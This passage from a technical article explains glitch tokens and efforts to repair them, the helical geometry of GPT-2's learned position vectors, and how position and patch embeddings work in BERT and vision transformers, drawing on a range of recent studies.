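Across ten models, GlitchMiner found an average of 612 glitch tokens among the first 1,000 tokens it tested, and 368 among the next 1,000. That is about a tenth more than earlier methods found, including Land and Bartolo's weight-based indicators. This modest gap suggests that the weights already contain much of the information needed to find tokens that a model can't repeat. GlitchMiner also depends on the embeddings' geometry, since it searches by moving from neighbour to neighbour. High entropy doesn't reliably identify tokens on which a model is confidently wrong, as ChatGPT seemed to be about " SolidGoldMagikarp".

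### How many glitch tokens current models have

In 2026, *GlitchPatch* applied the three-part test to every entry in the vocabularies of ten models. By this standard, 17.17% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's vocabulary and 11.86% of Qwen3.8-27B's are glitch tokens.

Under-training can't account for this many glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo typically confirmed 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary as under-trained. Even if 1% of Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary were under-trained and all of those tokens were glitch tokens, they would make up less than a tenth of the model's glitch tokens. Li and colleagues also found that glitch tokens made up more than 2% of the text, on average, in three collections of chat and instruction data, which means many of them are fairly common. One of their examples is "hierarchy", which GPT-3.5-Turbo misspelled.

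*GlitchPatch* repeats the count under stricter definitions in an appendix. The table gives the results for four of the models as shares of the vocabulary.

| Model | Fails to repeat | Fails to repeat or spell | Fails any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 9.1% | 12.9% | 17.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 7.8% | 10.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.8% | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 9.6% | 13.8% | 19.5% |

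Counting letters is the most questionable task, because models are known to be bad at it. Leaving it out removes 15% to 29% of the glitch tokens, depending on the model. The appendix argues that these failures are largely specific to the tokens, since each model can count the characters of at least 80% of its vocabulary. But some tokens are harder to count than others. Probes recover the letters of long tokens less well than those of short ones, so a long word may fail even if it is well trained.

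If failure to repeat is the only criterion, 55% of the glitch tokens remain across the ten models. That is still far more than Land and Bartolo found, partly because *GlitchPatch* counts a token as a failure after one inexact copy, while their test was harder to fail. *GlitchPatch* also includes incomplete pieces of characters, which Land and Bartolo left out.

The two Llama models have the same vocabulary, but the larger one has 6,148 fewer glitch tokens. Li and colleagues found a similar difference between the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, whose sets of glitch tokens overlapped by only 34%. So whether a token is a glitch token in this broad sense depends heavily on how well the rest of the model can process the token's vector.

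### Changing the input to find the cause

An association between unusual vectors and glitch behaviour doesn't show that the vectors cause it. One test is to give the model the same text with different vectors. *GlitchPatch* does this by splitting a glitch token into other tokens that spell the same string, leaving the weights unchanged.

The simplest way to split a token is to delete the tokenizer's rule for creating it. This repaired 37% of the glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 41% of those in Qwen3.8-27B, but it also made 9.7% and 6.5% of the normal tokens fail. For example, "rastructure" is a glitch token in Qwen3.8-27B, but the tokenizer uses it to build "Infrastructure". Without the rule, the tokenizer also split "Infrastructure", and the model failed on it.

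*GlitchPatch* therefore leaves the tokenizer unchanged and replaces only the glitch tokens. For each, it considers every way to cover the same bytes with normal tokens, using at most eight extra tokens. It ranks these sequences by how often their parts fail on additional prompts, tests the top eight on the full model and keeps the best performer if it also passes a separate set of checks. Across the ten models, the replacements repaired 85.10% of glitch tokens on average, ranging from 80.5% to 91.0%. Text without a replaced token reaches the model unchanged, so the method cannot worsen how the model handles normal tokens.

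The replacement changes neither the text nor the weights, so the failures depend on how the input is divided. This is good evidence that most of them arise when the model reads the token. The researchers also placed 1,000 glitch tokens per model in natural passages and measured how well the model predicted the 32 tokens that followed. Replacing each glitch token with its pieces lowered the loss on those 32 tokens by 3.8% on average, which suggests that the pieces gave the model more useful information than the single vector had.

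It is less clear that the original vectors were defective. Splitting a token can make it easier to spell and count even if its vector is good. That can't be the whole explanation, because splitting tokens into single characters or bytes repaired only 48% to 54% of them in the three models tested. But much of the 85% repair rate comes from choosing among many alternatives. In Qwen3.8-27B, *GlitchPatch* repaired 72% of the tokens when it tried only the top-ranked sequence and 87.5% when it tried eight. Some tokens may have failed by a narrow margin, so that almost any change to the input had a chance of correcting the answer.

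GlitchEdit, an earlier method from 2026 by some of the same researchers, changes the vectors themselves. In the version that *GlitchPatch* uses for comparison, it mixes a glitch token's embedding with those of one to ten normal neighbours, tries different proportions and keeps an edit if the model's behaviour improves. This repaired 58.4% of the glitch tokens on average, ranging from 51% in DeepSeek-VL2 to 66% in Gemma-4-31B. It is the most direct causal evidence that a token's vector matters, because the text, its tokenization and the model's layers stay the same. But with tied embeddings, the edit also changes the token's output row, so the improvement could come from the vector's role in either input or output. GlitchEdit also chooses the best of many attempts, so only a comparison with random edits of the same size could show whether moving a vector towards normal tokens is what helps.

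## The shape of learned position vectors in language models

GPT-2's table of position vectors is much smaller than its token embedding matrix. It has 1,024 rows, one for each position in the context, and they avoid two problems with token embeddings. Nearly every row gets trained, because any text that fills the context uses every position. We also already know what each row represents, since row 500 marks position 500. We still need to explain how training arranges the rows.

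### A helix in GPT-2's table

If you plot one coordinate of the position vectors against position, it often rises and falls like a sine wave or a slightly more pointed triangle wave. In GPT-2 small, the first three principal components of the vectors account for about 90% of their variance. The vectors form a helix when plotted on these components, with the positions in order along it.

The same plot shows a clear helix in eight of nine models with GPT-2's design. OpenAI trained four of the nine, and Stanford trained the other five on public web text. The curve for GPT-2 XL, the largest of OpenAI's four, is only loosely helical. The Stanford helices are less smooth and have more turns, so the design alone doesn't determine the number of turns.

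The vectors at both ends of the table depart from the helix. Position 0 is always an outlier, since models treat the first position in a special way. Position 1,023 is also an outlier, possibly because it got no training. No later token can attend to it, and its own prediction was never scored if training scored only predictions of tokens inside the 1,024-token window. In OpenAI's models, the first hundred or so vectors also stray from the helix. They are more widely spaced and rely partly on other dimensions, and three components account for substantially more of the variance when these vectors are excluded.

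### Separate room for tokens and positions

GPT-2 adds a token embedding to a position vector, so "aunt" at position 3 could in principle give the same sum as "niece" at position 6. Such collisions are unlikely because position vectors vary strongly in only about 40 of the 768 coordinates and hardly at all in the rest, while token embeddings vary less than usual in those 40. The effect is almost the same as reserving a few coordinates for position.

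The separation also appears in measurements that don't depend on the choice of coordinates. About 30 directions capture most of the position table, while the token table spreads over many more. Those 30 are largely the directions in which token embeddings vary least. They also overlap slightly with the token table's strongest directions, probably because the mean token embedding is large in some of the position coordinates. If so, the overlap doesn't make tokens harder to tell from positions, because every token shares the same offset.

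It is less clear why position uses so few coordinates, since a rotated copy of GPT-2 could spread position over all 768 and behave identically. There are two possible explanations, both guesses. The Adam optimiser may favour aligning position with individual coordinates, as it seems to do for extreme values inside the model. The gain in each normalisation layer may also favour this alignment, because it scales coordinates one at a time and can strengthen or weaken position separately only if position has its own coordinates.

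Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, reports that the highest cosine similarity between a token embedding and a position vector is 0.15, for a glitch token. This is weak evidence of separation between tokens and positions, because random directions in 768 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. Among 51 million random pairs, the number of token–position pairs in GPT-2 small, the highest cosine would be about 0.2. The match between the directions of the position vectors and the low-variance directions of the token table is better evidence.

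### Steady lengths

Gibson also plotted the lengths of the position vectors in GPT-2 small, medium and large, and found only moderate variation after the first 100 places. This steadiness would help the model cope with normalisation. Write $e_t$ for the token embedding and $p_i$ for the position vector. Apart from fixed constants, the first layer receives

$$\frac{e_t + p_i}{\lVert e_t + p_i \rVert} \approx \frac{e_t + p_i}{\sqrt{\lVert e_t\rVert^2 + \lVert p_i\rVert^2}},$$

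where the approximation treats the two vectors as perpendicular. The position vector appears in the denominator, so it can change how strongly the token comes through. Take a token embedding of length 4. With a position vector of length 3, the denominator is 5 and the token part has length 0.8 after normalisation. If the position vector had length 4 at some other place, the token part would shrink to 0.71 there. If all position vectors have the same length, the same token comes through equally strongly everywhere. The approximation is fairly good even in the worst case: for lengths of 4 and 3, a cosine of 0.15 makes the true denominator 7% larger.

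A helix of constant radius centred at the origin would not by itself give the position vectors steady lengths, because points near its ends are farther from the origin than points in the middle. The lengths could still be equal if the helix narrowed towards its ends, like a spiral drawn on a ball, or if the dimensions outside the plot made up the difference. Some of the GPT-2 plots show a varying radius.

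### What a helix makes easy

An idealised helix places position $i$ at

$$p(i) = (\cos \omega i,\ \sin \omega i,\ ci),$$

where $\omega$ is the turn per place and $c$ the climb per place. With a turn of 30° and a climb of 0.1, place 0 is at (1, 0, 0) and place 3 at (0, 1, 0.3). Place 12 is at (1, 0, 1.2), directly above place 0, and only the third coordinate tells the two apart.

Moving $k$ places along applies the same rotation and the same shift wherever one starts:

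$$p(i+k) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos \omega k & -\sin \omega k & 0 \\ \sin \omega k & \cos \omega k & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} p(i) + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \\ ck \end{pmatrix}.$$

The dot product of the circular parts of $p(i)$ and $p(j)$ is

$$\cos \omega i \cos \omega j + \sin \omega i \sin \omega j = \cos \omega(i-j),$$

which depends only on the distance between the places. An attention layer can use this to look back a fixed number of places. If its query matrix turns the circular part back by $\omega k$, the score for a key at $j$ becomes $\cos \omega(i-k-j)$, which is highest at $j = i-k$. One matrix does this for every $i$. The model has some need for such an operation, because common phrases and many rules of grammar depend on how far apart words are, and some attention heads look mainly at the previous token.

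A straight line can't do the same job. If $p(i) = ci$, then for a fixed query the score is a linear function of $j$, so it can only peak at the first or latest position. The climb of the helix can still add a mild preference for recent positions, which helps choose between $i-k$ and the positions a full turn earlier.

However, a slow helix can't pick out single positions. If one turn takes 400 positions, the cosine between the target and its neighbour is 0.99988, so the score would have to be in the thousands for attention to clearly favour the target. If one turn takes 10 positions, the cosine is 0.81. A head that attends precisely to the previous token therefore probably needs faster waves, which would lie in the 10% of the variance that the three-dimensional plot leaves out.

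*On Position Embeddings in BERT* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2021) calls a set of position vectors translation invariant if the similarity of any two depends only on how far apart their positions are. The fixed sine and cosine vectors of the original transformer have this property, because the dot product of the vectors for positions $i$ and $j$ is a sum of terms $\cos \omega_m(i-j)$. This sum falls steadily only up to a distance of about 50 positions.

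For dot products between position vectors to stay exactly the same under shifts in position, the vectors must be made of waves. If shifting every position by one leaves all dot products unchanged, a single orthogonal matrix $R$ carries each vector to the next, so $p(i) = R^i p(0)$. Every orthogonal matrix splits into rotations in separate planes, plus directions that it keeps or flips, so every coordinate of $p(i)$ is a mix of sines and cosines in $i$. *Weierstrass Positional Encoding for Vision Transformers* (2026) states the general result that any exact, finite-dimensional encoding of this kind consists of periodic parts. A helix lacks this invariance because its climb of $c$ per position adds $c^2ij$ to the dot product, although the distance between two of its points depends only on $i-j$.

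### Other reasons for the curve

A helix would be useful, but it may have formed for another reason, such as normalisation. If the position vectors lay on a straight line through the origin, they would differ mainly in length, which normalisation largely removes, whereas vectors on a circle differ in direction. This argument is weaker because the model adds the token embedding to the position vector before normalising, so the position vector's length still matters a little.

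A limit on vector length would also favour a curve. Suppose training keeps the vectors short, but those for neighbouring positions must stay a distance $d$ apart. A straight line of 1,024 positions centred at the origin then extends about $512d$ from the origin. A circle with the same spacing has a radius of about $163d$, and a coil with several turns can be even smaller.

A third explanation starts from smoothness. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, averaged the residual stream at each place over 6,400 texts, layer by layer, and subtracted the overall average. At the input, this should recover approximately the position vectors themselves. They then compared all $T$ places in a matrix $G$ of cosine similarities and proved that

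$$\frac{1}{T}\big\lVert G - F_kB(F_kB)^\top \big\rVert \le \frac{6}{(8k)^m}\,\Delta_m,$$

where $F_k$ holds the $k$ slowest cosine waves, $B$ mixes them, and $\Delta_m$ measures how abruptly the similarities change from place to place (using differences of order $m$). With ten waves and $m = 2$, the error is at most about a thousandth of $\Delta_2$. So if neighbouring places have gradually changing similarities, a few slow waves are enough to describe the whole table. In GPT-2, the ten lowest frequencies account for 99.7% of the matrix of dot products between positions.

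The theorem assumes smoothness, and whether a model has it seems to depend on the training text. Song and Zhong trained a small GPT-style model on addition problems written digit by digit. The ten lowest frequencies accounted for only about half of its similarity matrix, even though its context had just 33 positions. Neighbouring characters in a sum can have quite different roles, while little changes between positions 600 and 601 in ordinary prose.

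Smoothness predicts a low-dimensional curve, but none of the three explanations predicts how many turns the curve makes. All three causes could operate at once, and none is established as the reason for GPT-2's helix.

### Periodicity that comes and goes

In *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, Luo and Love (2025) compared position vectors across several model families by averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs of positions the same distance apart. In every size of GPT-2, the average rises and falls with distance, as expected from a helix. The smaller models of Galactica, a family trained on academic papers, show a similar periodic pattern, but in the 6.7-billion-parameter version similarity mostly declines with distance.

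In OPT, a family of models trained on general text, the version with 350 million parameters resembles GPT-2, but the smallest version, with 125 million, and the larger ones lack GPT-2's periodic structure, so there is no simple trend with size. CodeParrot, which uses GPT-2's design but was trained on Python code, has its own patterns, which differ between its two sizes. When Luo and Love trained GPT-2 small from scratch on neuroscience articles, the similarity between position vectors fell weakly up to a distance of about 450, dipped below zero and returned to it. They saw this whether the text ran forwards, backwards or in shuffled order.

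Training generally produces position vectors that differ from the fixed sinusoids. Halvdansson (2025), in *What do learned positional embeddings look like?*, found that newly learned vectors for 256 positions differed substantially from the sinusoids. Song and Zhong report that GPT-2's pattern is more concentrated in low frequencies than the sinusoids are. A language model can evidently work with several arrangements. Luo and Love leave open whether the oscillations help or are an artefact of training.

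### BERT's break at position 128

BERT and RoBERTa fill in masked words using the text on both sides. In *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, Wang and Chen (2020) compared the position vectors of BERT and RoBERTa with GPT-2's. In BERT, nearby positions have similar vectors, but the similarities between distant positions follow no clear pattern. BERT's map of similarities has a visible break at position 128.

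The break comes from BERT's training schedule. Its developers first trained it on sequences of 128 tokens and only then on sequences of 512. The rows from 128 onwards were not trained on any text during the first stage, and by the time their training began, the earlier rows were already arranged. Wang and Chen trained a simplified RoBERTa with a small batch size like BERT's, and its map looked much like BERT's but had no break. Like the embeddings of under-trained tokens, the position vectors reflect which data the model was trained on.

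Wang and Chen suggest that masked models need exact positions less because the words on either side usually give enough context, but this can't be the whole explanation. ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, also learns from masked words, yet its position vectors lie in a small subspace made up of pairs of waves at different frequencies. OPT predicts the next token, like GPT-2, but most of its versions have no comparable periodic pattern.

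### Reading a place from its vector

To measure how much information about order the vectors contain, Wang and Chen trained a linear regression to predict each position from its vector, using the first 512 positions and testing on held-out ones. They also trained a logistic regression to predict which of two positions comes later. Finally, they put each set of vectors into a new language model whose other weights were randomly initialized, and compared normal positions with a version that used only every fourth vector.

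| Position vectors | Average error in place number | Pairs put in wrong order | Perplexity, normal positions | Perplexity, every fourth vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 34.14 | 19.72% | 12.45 | 323.12 |
| RoBERTa | 6.06 | 7.23% | 12.61 | 14.44 |
| GPT-2 | 1.03 | 1.56% | 25.83 | 25.74 |
| Fixed sinusoids | 0.0 | 5.08% | not tested | not tested |

(Perplexity measures prediction error, and lower is better. These figures are for the larger of two text collections. Masked and next-token models do different tasks, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.)

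The regression predicts position from GPT-2's vectors with an average error of about one position. Always guessing the middle position would give an average error of 128, so even BERT's vectors contain a good deal of information about position. The regression works on held-out positions because the vectors follow a regular curve.

GPT-2's lower error on the ordering test doesn't show that its vectors represent order better than the sinusoids do. A linear function of the sinusoids can predict the position number perfectly, and subtracting one prediction from the other would put any two positions in order. If the classifier received both vectors, its 5% error on the sinusoids comes from how it was fitted, not from missing information.

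Using every fourth vector barely affected GPT-2's result. Every fourth point on a helix forms another helix with a larger turn per step, so a new model may use it equally well. With BERT's vectors, perplexity jumped from 12 to 323. This fits Wang and Chen's view that these vectors mainly mark close neighbours, but it could also mean that one training run failed. On the smaller text collection, perplexity rose only from 148 to 199.

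BERT's learned position vectors are useful for tracking distance, despite their low score for absolute place. Wang and colleagues gave BERT texts consisting of one repeated word, so that differences in first-layer attention could only come from position. They scored how strongly attention depended on anything besides distance, with 0 as the ideal. BERT scored 0.99 without position vectors and 0.014 with learned ones, leaving out its special first token. The fixed sinusoids scored 0.21. BERT had therefore learned to treat equal distances nearly alike, although nothing in its design required this.

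Researchers have interpreted GPT-2's position vectors more fully than any token embeddings. A linear function recovers the position number from its vector almost exactly, whereas probes recovered the spelling of only a third of held-out tokens from GPT-2 medium's embeddings. But position is also much easier to recover, because it is a single property with known, ordered labels, and the table contains an example of every value. Researchers have no comparable list of properties for a token such as "aunt".

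A vector's place along the helix corresponds to its position in the text, but a full turn of the helix has no known counterpart. If a turn matched the length of a typical sentence or paragraph, the peaks in similarity between position vectors should fall at similar distances in different models, but Luo and Love found that they don't.

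## Patch embeddings and position vectors in vision transformers

A vision transformer uses a matrix $E$ to turn the pixels of any patch into a vector, so it has no table of patch embeddings to search. One can try to interpret either the columns of $E$, called filters, which are the same for every image, or the vector that the filters jointly produce from a particular patch. A patch's vector may be easy to interpret even if no single filter is.

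### What the filters look like

In ViT-Large with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, each filter has 3,072 weights, which can be displayed as a small colour picture. Dosovitskiy and colleagues published pictures of the filters' leading principal components, not of individual filters. The components are mostly smooth gradients and stripes of various widths and directions, and they call them plausible building blocks for a simplified description of the fine structure within a patch.

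Convolutional networks, the standard design for images before transformers, also begin by multiplying pixels by learned filters. AlexNet, an influential example from 2012, slides 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels across the image in steps of four pixels. Many of its individual filters are recognisable as stripes in a particular direction or blobs of colour. In a vision transformer, similar patterns appear in the principal components of the filters, while the individual filters look noisier.

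The change-of-basis argument accounts for much of this difference. AlexNet applies a non-linear function to the output of each filter separately, so mixing its filters would change its behaviour. A vision transformer sends the outputs of its filters straight into the residual stream, where a rotation changes nothing that the model does. To see what a rotation does to the filters, write $E$ as a sum of pixel patterns $u_i$ at right angles to one another, each with a strength $s_i$ and a direction $v_i$ in the stream:

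$$E = \sum_i s_i\,u_i v_i^\top, \qquad f_j = \sum_i s_i\,v_{ij}\,u_i.$$

Filter $j$, given by the second formula, is a mixture of all the patterns. Rotating the stream changes the directions $v_i$, and therefore the mixtures, but not the patterns or their strengths. Suppose a hundred patterns of equal strength have random directions in the stream. Each pattern accounts for about 1% of a typical filter's squared length, so the filter looks like noise even though all hundred patterns are clean. Principal component analysis separates the patterns.

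The random starting weights probably add some noise too. In plain gradient descent, each step changes every filter by a weighted sum of the patches in the batch. Photographs are mostly smooth, so these sums are too, and much of the fine grain in the starting weights may survive training. The leading components leave out most of this grain. Orderly components are weak evidence of which patterns a model detects, because almost any set of weighted sums of photograph patches has smooth waves as its leading components.

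The training method also affects the filters. Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues (2025) remark in *Quick ViTs* that the filters of DINOv2, trained on unlabelled images, look different from those of DeiT III, trained on labelled ones. In their own networks, DINOv2's training method gave finer but less clear patterns than DeiT III's. They judged this by eye, and their pictures show only their own networks, whose filters have to obey certain symmetries.

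Those symmetries give the coordinates a partial meaning in advance. In the networks of Nordström and colleagues, an eighth of the coordinates keep their values under 90-degree rotations and reflections of the patch. Another eighth keep their values under rotations but change sign under reflections, and the rest follow other fixed rules. The networks were at least as accurate as ordinary ones on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A designer can thus decide how each coordinate responds to rotations and reflections without losing accuracy, though this doesn't determine which pattern the coordinate detects.

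### A patch's vector as a summary of its pixels

If $x$ is the list of a patch's pixel values, the patch embedding is $z = xE$, so each of its coordinates is a weighted sum of pixels. If $E$ is square and no filter is a weighted sum of the others, $E$ has an inverse, and $zE^{-1} = x$ recovers every pixel exactly. If the embedding has more coordinates than the patch has pixel values, exact recovery is still possible as long as no two patches share an embedding. If it has fewer, exact recovery is impossible. The table applies this to four of the models Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained.

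| Model | Patch size | Pixel values per patch | Width of stream | Can the embedding determine the patch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 16 × 16 | 768 | 768 | yes |
| ViT-Large | 16 × 16 | 768 | 1,024 | yes |
| ViT-Huge | 14 × 14 | 588 | 1,280 | yes |
| ViT-Large | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 1,024 | no |

A "yes" means only that the sizes allow the pixels to be recovered. A random square matrix almost always has an inverse, which helps explain why models can also learn with a frozen random patch projection. Training is unlikely to make the matrix exactly non-invertible. But recovering the pixels means dividing each pattern by its strength, which magnifies rounding errors in the weakest patterns. Dosovitskiy and colleagues don't report how weak those patterns are in a trained model.

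With 32-pixel patches, at least 2,048 independent pixel patterns have no effect on the embedding. ViT-Large evidently works without them, reaching 84.4% on ImageNet, compared with 86.3% for 16-pixel patches after the same amount of pretraining. Some of that gap probably comes from having a quarter as many patches rather than from the lost detail.

### A flat patch and a vertical edge

A toy patch of 2 by 2 grey pixels shows what one can read from such a vector. List the pixels in the order top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right, and take four filters:

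- brightness, ½(1, 1, 1, 1)
- left–right contrast, ½(−1, 1, −1, 1)
- top–bottom contrast, ½(−1, −1, 1, 1)
- diagonal contrast, ½(1, −1, −1, 1)

| Patch | Pixels | Brightness | Left–right | Top–bottom | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | (4, 4, 4, 4) | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edge, dark to light | (2, 6, 2, 6) | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Edge, light to dark | (6, 2, 6, 2) | 8 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Uneven | (0, 8, 4, 4) | 8 | 4 | 0 | −4 |

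The flat patch and the first edge are equally bright and differ only in left–right contrast. Multiplying each filter by its output and adding the results recovers the edge: (4, 4, 4, 4) + (−2, 2, −2, 2) = (2, 6, 2, 6). If the model had only the first two filters, it couldn't distinguish this edge from the uneven patch.

Rotating the first two filters by 45 degrees produces one filter that measures only the left column of pixels and one that measures only the right column. A linear probe can still recover brightness from the sum of their outputs and contrast from the difference.

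No linear probe, however, can detect both kinds of edge while rejecting flat patches. The flat patch is the average of the two edges, so its score on any linear probe is the average of their scores. If both edges score above zero, the flat patch does too.

Objects have the same problem. A linear probe with weights $w$ computes

$$(xE) \cdot w = x \cdot (Ew),$$

which is just another weighted sum of pixels, so the probe compares every patch with one fixed template. A cat's ear can be lighter or darker than its background and can appear anywhere in the patch. The average of many such patches is a blur with no ear in it, yet it would have to score as high as a typical ear.

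Colour gives a linear probe some clues, such as blue for sky. Linear classifiers on raw pixels correctly label roughly 40% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 10% for guessing. Those images are 32 by 32 pixels, the same size as one of ViT-Large's bigger patches. After fine-tuning, ViT-Huge uses all its layers to classify 99.5% of them correctly.

A weighted sum of a patch embedding's components can recover brightness, colour and edges at a given position and direction, as long as $E$ preserves them. An invertible patch embedding also keeps all the information about objects in the patch's pixels, so the objects can be decoded in principle, but not with a linear probe.

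### Visual tokens are different vectors

Research that matches image patches with words usually studies vectors from a much later stage than the patch embeddings. A multimodal language model, which answers questions about pictures, typically contains a vision transformer that has already learned to match images with captions. This image encoder runs the patches through its layers, and a small network called a projector converts the outputs into vectors as wide as the language model's token embeddings. Researchers call these vectors visual tokens, although they don't come from a vocabulary.

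Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, listed the rows of the language model's input embedding matrix that had the highest cosine similarity to each visual token. They also clustered the visual tokens and found that many barely change from one image to another. They call most of these dead tokens, which make up about 30% of all visual tokens. Deleting the dead tokens raised the average benchmark score of LLaVA-1.5, a multimodal model, from 52.7 to 53.7, while deleting the same number of other visual tokens lowered it to 50.1.

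Fan and colleagues call the remaining 60% or so alive and report that only these have image-specific meaning. However, they define alive tokens as those left after removing the other groups, and they identified the meaning of far fewer than 60%. Among visual tokens inside the marked outline of a labelled object, only about 2% matched the object's label when they entered the language model, and about 10% did after the seventh layer. Five random picks from a vocabulary of 32,000 would include the label about 0.02% of the time, so the matches aren't chance, but the lookup misses nearly all object tokens.

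A vector can encode an object in ways that its nearest neighbours don't reveal, so a missed label doesn't mean that the information is absent. Fan and colleagues also drew pictures in which an object fitted inside a single patch. The model recognised six objects and got the colour and number right for five of them. They conclude that one visual token can hold several properties. The test is small, though, and the encoder's attention layers could have copied information from that patch to others before the language model received anything.

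These matches with words are not evidence about $xE$. The encoder's layers are non-linear and combine information from different patches, so they can recognise an ear of any brightness in any position, which the filters can't.

### Rows and columns in the position vectors

Dosovitskiy and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each of ViT-Large's learned position vectors and all the others, and drew the results as maps of the image. Vectors tend to be more similar when their patches are close together or in the same row or column. In larger grids, the similarity sometimes also rises and falls like a wave, though the exact pattern depends on the training settings.

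A simple formula reproduces the rows and columns. Suppose the vector for row $r$ and column $c$ is a row part plus a column part, $p_{r,c} = a_r + b_c$, and the two parts are at right angles. Then

$$p_{r,c} \cdot p_{r',c'} = a_r \cdot a_{r'} + b_c \cdot b_{c'}.$$

If all the parts have length 1 and those for distant rows or columns are perpendicular, two distant patches in the same row have a cosine of 0.5, and patches far apart in both directions have a cosine of 0. The map for one patch therefore shows a cross centred on that patch. If neighbouring rows and columns also have similar parts, similarity decreases gradually with distance.

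Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested whether building in this structure helps by training ViT-Base with different kinds of position information. They scored each version by fitting a linear classifier on ImageNet with five labelled images per class.

| Position information | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.4% |
| One learned vector per patch | 64.2% |
| Learned row vector joined to learned column vector | 64.0% |
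| Learned encoding of the offset between patches | 64.0% |

The third version has a two-dimensional structure designed by hand, but training sets its numbers. It gives each row and each column a vector of 384 numbers and concatenates the two, which is a special case of $a_r + b_c$. An ordinary table of position vectors can learn the same arrangement, but this design could still have made learning easier because it has 28 vectors to learn instead of 196. Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggest that a grid of 14 by 14 patches is small enough for every method to learn its layout easily.

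Vision transformers can use the patch grid explicitly when they are fine-tuned on larger images. These images contain more patches than the model has position vectors, so the missing vectors are interpolated from their neighbours in two dimensions. This would make little sense if neighbouring vectors were unrelated.

Position and content share more space here than in GPT-2, whose token embeddings vary little in the directions that position uses. In ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches, if $E$ has an inverse,

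$$xE + p = (x + pE^{-1})\,E,$$

so adding a position vector has the same effect as adding a fixed pattern to the pixels. For any patch at one place, there is some list of pixel values that would produce exactly the same input vector at another place. That list may look nothing like a photograph, or may need impossible pixel values. The model can therefore separate position from content only to the extent that these patterns are rare in real images.

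### Scrambling position in a trained model

ViT-Base lost less than three points of accuracy when trained without position information. Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) found in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* that removing the position vectors from a trained model lowers accuracy far more. One ViT-Base model classified 81.2% of ImageNet images correctly, but only 24.9% with its position vectors set to zero and 28.5% with them shuffled among the patches. Across four models, shuffling lowered accuracy by between 49 and 58 points. The tests differ from those of 2020, but the contrast suggests that a trained model depends on position much more than classification requires.

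Attention doesn't depend on the order of its inputs, so shuffling the position vectors is equivalent to cutting up the picture and rearranging the pieces. A linear probe could still identify every patch's original place almost perfectly from the vectors entering the third block, because each place still had its own position vector. However, the shuffle destroyed the similarity between the position vectors of neighbouring places.

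Mannes and colleagues then looked for position information inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. They trained one for each of four models on the residual stream entering the third block. Of 3,840 features, they selected the 18 to 24 per model that responded most to particular rows or columns. In their main model, ten of these features responded to rows and ten to columns. In each group, nine features covered one or two adjacent rows or columns each, and together they covered the whole grid in order.

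Removing these 20 features reduced a probe's accuracy on exact position from 99.7% to 22.9%, while removing 20 random features left it at 99.1%. Removing only the row features made the row much harder to predict but hardly affected predictions of the column. So the model represents row and column separately, as the similarity maps suggested.

To test whether classification depends on the features, Mannes and colleagues swapped them between patches of the same image, so that each patch had the row and column features of another. They compared this with using features from the same patch of a different image, which disturbs the vectors but keeps position correct. The table covers the three models that have a classifier.

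| Model | Unaltered | Features from same patch, other image | Features from other patch, same image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-Base | 81.2% | 80.8% | 56.0% | 24.8 points |
| AugReg | 78.6% | 77.9% | 53.7% | 24.2 points |
| SAM | 81.0% | 80.7% | 49.3% | 31.4 points |

Permuting the positional features therefore causes a drop of 24 to 31 points. This is smaller than the drop from shuffling the position vectors themselves, probably because the first two blocks have already run with every patch in its proper place. The permutation also leaves some position information in the stream, because the autoencoder doesn't capture everything there. A probe could still identify the exact place of 50% to 90% of patches afterward, depending on the model.

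### Models with no position vector at the input

Mannes and colleagues compared these models with four vision transformers that use rotary encoding. In the rotary models, half of the coordinate pairs in each query and key rotate by an angle set by the patch's row, and the other half by an angle set by its column. The vectors entering the first layer contain no position information. A rotary model and one with learned position vectors, trained with the same recipe, both classified 84.6% of images correctly, so good classification evidently doesn't require position information in the input vectors.

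The rotary models still need positional information. Without any rotations, the accuracy of the rotary model in that comparison fell to 38.8%. Rotations encode only how far apart two patches are, so a patch's absolute position must come from elsewhere, apparently the border of the image. At the input to the fifth block, probes identified the row or column of border patches with 95% to 100% accuracy, compared with 14% to 56% for patches at the centre.

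A rotary model also supplies position information again in every block. When Mannes and colleagues switched off the rotations in only the first six blocks, later blocks rebuilt 50% to 71% of the lost spatial structure, measured by whether nearby patches have similar vectors. Models with position vectors at the input didn't recover after losing their positional features.

Another model has both position vectors and rotations. Removing the rotations slightly improved a probe's accuracy at identifying a patch's position, from 85.1% to 88.6%, but reduced the model's classification accuracy from 80.5% to 37.4%. The position vectors made position readable but couldn't replace the rotations, and probing those vectors alone would not have shown this.

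These results come from small and medium-sized models at one image resolution, and only one pair of models shares a training recipe. Mannes and colleagues had to intervene differently in the two kinds of model, so they don't compare the sizes of the effects.

### The same pixels in a different place

Shi, Birsak and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry without Position?*, studied how position affects the final vectors of 14 vision transformers, and reported results for 13 of them in each test. In the first test, they took two crops of the same picture, one shifted sideways from the other by one to three patches. Each patch in the overlap has the same pixels in both crops but a different position. They measured the cosine similarity between each shared patch's two final vectors, then repeated the test with shared patches given the same position in both crops.

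| Model | Position encoding | Similarity, shift of three | After aligning positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | learned vectors | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| CLIP | learned vectors | 0.67 | 0.87 |
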